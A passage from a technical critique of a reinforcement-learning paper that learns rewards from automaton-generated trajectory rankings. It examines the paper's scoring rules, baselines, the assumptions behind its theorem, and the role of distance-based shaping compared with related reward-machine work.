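| Segment B | office, 1.20 | none, 1.45 | coffee, 1.72 | none, 0.80 | 5.17 |

B scores higher than A even though it never delivers the coffee, because its score counts the same future delivery four times, while A stops accumulating value once the job is done.

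A combined rule adds the two scores, with a third weight for the teacher's values. If that weight is 1, A scores 22.5 and B 14.2, which is the right order again. Alinejad and colleagues trained agents with the first rule and the combined rule, but not with the second rule alone.

They did check the scores on 200 trajectories from one task, Dungeon Quest. The scores correlated strongly (0.92) with how much of the task the agent had completed. But this check used the combined rule, which counts completed subgoals, so some of the correlation is built in. A second check used the sum of teacher values alone. They ran a trained agent 50 times from the end of each of 200 partial trajectories. It finished the task 94% of the time after high-scoring trajectories and 73% after low-scoring ones. The sum was therefore informative in this task, despite the problem in the coffee example.

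### What the reward function takes as input

The learned reward r̂((s, q), a) takes the environment state s, the automaton state q and the action a as input. The agent also observes q. All the memory is therefore in the automaton, and the reward function does not have to learn that the coffee came first.

The function still learns more than one number for each transition. Because it also takes s as input, it can give a higher reward to an agent walking towards the office than to one walking away. The result resembles the general reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues, whose states output reward functions instead of numbers.

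Training uses a margin instead of the Bradley–Terry model. For a preferred trajectory τₚ and a worse one τₙ, the loss is

max(0, m − [R̂(τₚ) − R̂(τₙ)])

where R̂ is the discounted sum of the learned rewards and m is the margin. With m = 1, totals of 0.6 for A and 0 for B give a loss of 0.4. Once the gap reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair has no further effect. This works well with a judge that never makes mistakes, and the automaton's answers are always consistent.

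In the static variant, an agent first moves at random. The program ranks pairs of its trajectories, fits the reward function once, and then trains the agent on it. A random agent rarely gets far in a long task, so these rankings may contain little information about the later stages. The dynamic variant repeats the whole cycle with trajectories from the current agent until its performance is stable. This should also help if the agent finds a way to collect learned reward without finishing the task, because its new trajectories will rank low and the next update can correct the reward.

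### Six tasks and four baselines

| Task | Environment | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Iron Sword Quest | 5 × 5 grid | Gather wood, stone and iron in order, then craft a sword |
| Dungeon Quest | 7 × 7 grid | Get a key, a sword from a chest and a shield, then defeat a dragon |
| Blind Craftsman | 6 × 6 grid | Alternate between wood and factory to make three tools, then go home |
| Building Bridge | 8 × 8 grid | Collect wood and iron in either order, then use the factory |
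| Mountain Car Collection | 20 positions on hilly ground | Collect three items in order and return to base, with limited energy |
| Warehouse Robotics | 6 × 8 area, continuous positions | Fetch a scanner, scan, return it, pick up an item, deliver it |

The last two tasks have more complicated inputs, but those inputs already include a record of the items collected or the steps completed, so these tasks test memory less than the others do.

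The four baselines all use rewards that somebody wrote by hand:

| Baseline | Subgoal in order | Subgoal out of order | Each step | Task complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known reward | +3 | −1 | −0.1 | +9 |
| Distillation with reward shaping | +1 | none | −0.1 | none |
| Reward machine, main text | +1 | none | −0.1 | none |
| Reward machine, appendix | +5 | −1 | −0.1 | +10 |
| LPOPL, based on temporal logic | change in potential | change in potential | −0.1 | +10 |

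The reward machine appears twice because the paper describes it in two different ways. The paper is also inconsistent about the LPOPL baseline, which uses potential-based shaping. This method gives every state a number called a potential and adds γ × (new potential) − (old potential) to the reward. States closer to success should have a higher potential, as in the version that Parac and colleagues use. *RLAF* describes the potential this way in its text, but its formula sets it to the number of transitions still needed, which is higher further from success. In the coffee task with γ = 0.9, fetching the coffee would then add 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1, while waiting without it would add only −0.2. The formula could be a misprint, but if the experiments used it, the baseline discouraged progress in the short term.

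The results are learning curves, mainly of reward divided by total steps taken. The dynamic variant did best in two of the four grid tasks. In the other two, both variants were competitive and often ahead of the baselines. Both also beat every baseline on Mountain Car Collection and Warehouse Robotics. In versions of the four grid tasks with continuous positions, the dynamic variant pulled ahead as training went on.

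The paper doesn't report how many comparisons the program made or how many times the researchers repeated each experiment. A theorem in its appendix shows only that halving the error in the learned reward takes about four times as many comparisons. A program needs almost no computation to make a comparison, and 200 trajectories already make 19,900 pairs, so we can infer little from the experiments about how many comparisons a person would have to provide.

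It is also unclear whether the curves show each agent's own training reward. If they do, they aren't comparable, because finishing a task with three subgoals and a final goal earns 18 under the known reward, before step penalties, but at most 4 under the main-text reward machine. Steps per episode is a fairer measure, and by that measure the three baselines that use the automaton also improved more slowly than the dynamic variant.

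In a further experiment, the researchers used the combined rule on larger maps of up to 20 × 20 cells. Agents with a teacher's values consistently learned more efficiently than agents without them. Some of these agents also used the teacher's values directly in their own learning, so the improvement can't be attributed to better rankings alone.

### What the near-optimality theorem assumes

Alinejad and colleagues prove that the trained agent's expected return is within ε of the best possible, measured by a true reward R* that may depend on history. The theorem covers finite environments and makes four assumptions:

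1. Whenever one trajectory ranks above another, its true return is higher by at least some fixed amount δ₀.
2. The learned reward is flexible enough to reproduce the true ordering.
3. With high probability, training brings the learned return within ε_r of the true return for most trajectories.
4. The agent tries every action in every pair of environment and automaton states infinitely often.

The proof depends mostly on the third assumption. Comparisons can't guarantee it, because doubling every learned reward preserves the ranking and still satisfies the margin but changes the distance from the true returns. The assumption also covers only "most" trajectories, and training may lead an agent to the exceptions. The proof puts any such error into a second term, ε_t, which it doesn't bound.

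The first assumption conflicts with the scoring rule if all that matters is finishing the task. An agent that stops three cells from the office and one that stops ten cells away have both delivered nothing, so their true returns are equal, but the rule ranks the closer agent higher. The theorem applies only if being closer is valuable in itself.

### Is it the learning or the distance?

The learned reward had information that the baselines lacked, so the experiments are weaker evidence against simply using an available automaton as the reward than they first appear. The scoring rule measures distance to the next subgoal, so the program needs the subgoals' locations, which none of the hand-written rewards uses. An agent searching for the office under the reward machine loses 0.1 per step in every direction, while the learned reward can increase as the agent gets closer. Standard automated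 shaping wouldn't supply this information, because Toro Icarte and colleagues assign potentials to machine states without using the agent's position.

Other studies have put distance directly into an automaton's reward, without learning from preferences. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Symbolic Automata-encoded Objectives*, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2022) reward the agent for reducing an estimate of the distance left in the whole task. If the agent is 5 cells from the coffee machine and the office is 12 cells beyond it, the estimate is 17, and moving one cell closer earns a reward of 1. On a 25 × 25 grid with three regions to visit in order, the agent learned relatively quickly with this reward. It learned nothing useful in 50,000 rounds of training when it was rewarded only for finishing, or when the reward was shaped using the automaton alone.

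*Numeric Reward Machines* (Levina, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that agents learned faster on a 41 × 41 grid with reward machines that used distance than with ordinary ones that used automated shaping.

They also had the calibration problem that Alinejad and colleagues want to avoid. One of their machines gives a reward of r for each step towards a target and R for reaching it. If there are two targets of the same kind on opposite sides of the agent, every step can bring it closer to one of them, so pacing back and forth forever yields a discounted total of r / (1 − γ). The agent will finish only if this is less than R. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, r has to be below 0.1.

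Another machine penalizes the agent at every step by its current distance to the next target. It failed on tasks with several targets until the researchers raised the final reward to 10,000 or more. Levina and colleagues do not identify the cause, but it is probably that reaching the first target starts a new and larger penalty. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted penalty is about 15 for staying one or two cells from the coffee machine, and about 101 for fetching the coffee and walking 20 cells to the office. The estimate that Balakrishnan and colleagues use avoids this jump because it includes the walk to the office from the start.

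So distance is probably responsible for much of the advantage in *RLAF*. Two more experiments could settle this, one using a reward machine with distance-based shaping and the other using the learned reward with w_d set to zero. Another useful comparison would be with *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), which compiles a written specification into a monitor that gives the agent shaped rewards directly. Alinejad and colleagues cite it but don't test it.

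Distance can also be misleading because the grid tasks use Manhattan distance, which ignores obstacles. An agent stuck across a river from the factory can outrank one that is walking around to the crossing. A person watching both would probably see which one was making progress.

### Putting a person back in

The same reward function could learn from human comparisons. Someone would still have to write the automaton's states and transitions, but not its rewards. This could require much less feedback than a Preference Transformer, which has to learn from the comparisons that coffee matters later. It might also be less sensitive to mistakes than REMAP, because a wrong answer would affect the rewards but not the transitions. The Bradley–Terry loss would suit human answers better than the margin loss, which handles contradictory answers poorly because it requires a gap for every recorded preference.

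The automaton would have to track every distinction in the history that the judge cares about. If people prefer hot coffee, but neither the automaton nor the environment state records how long ago the agent fetched it, training on more comparisons won't make the learned reward favor faster delivery.
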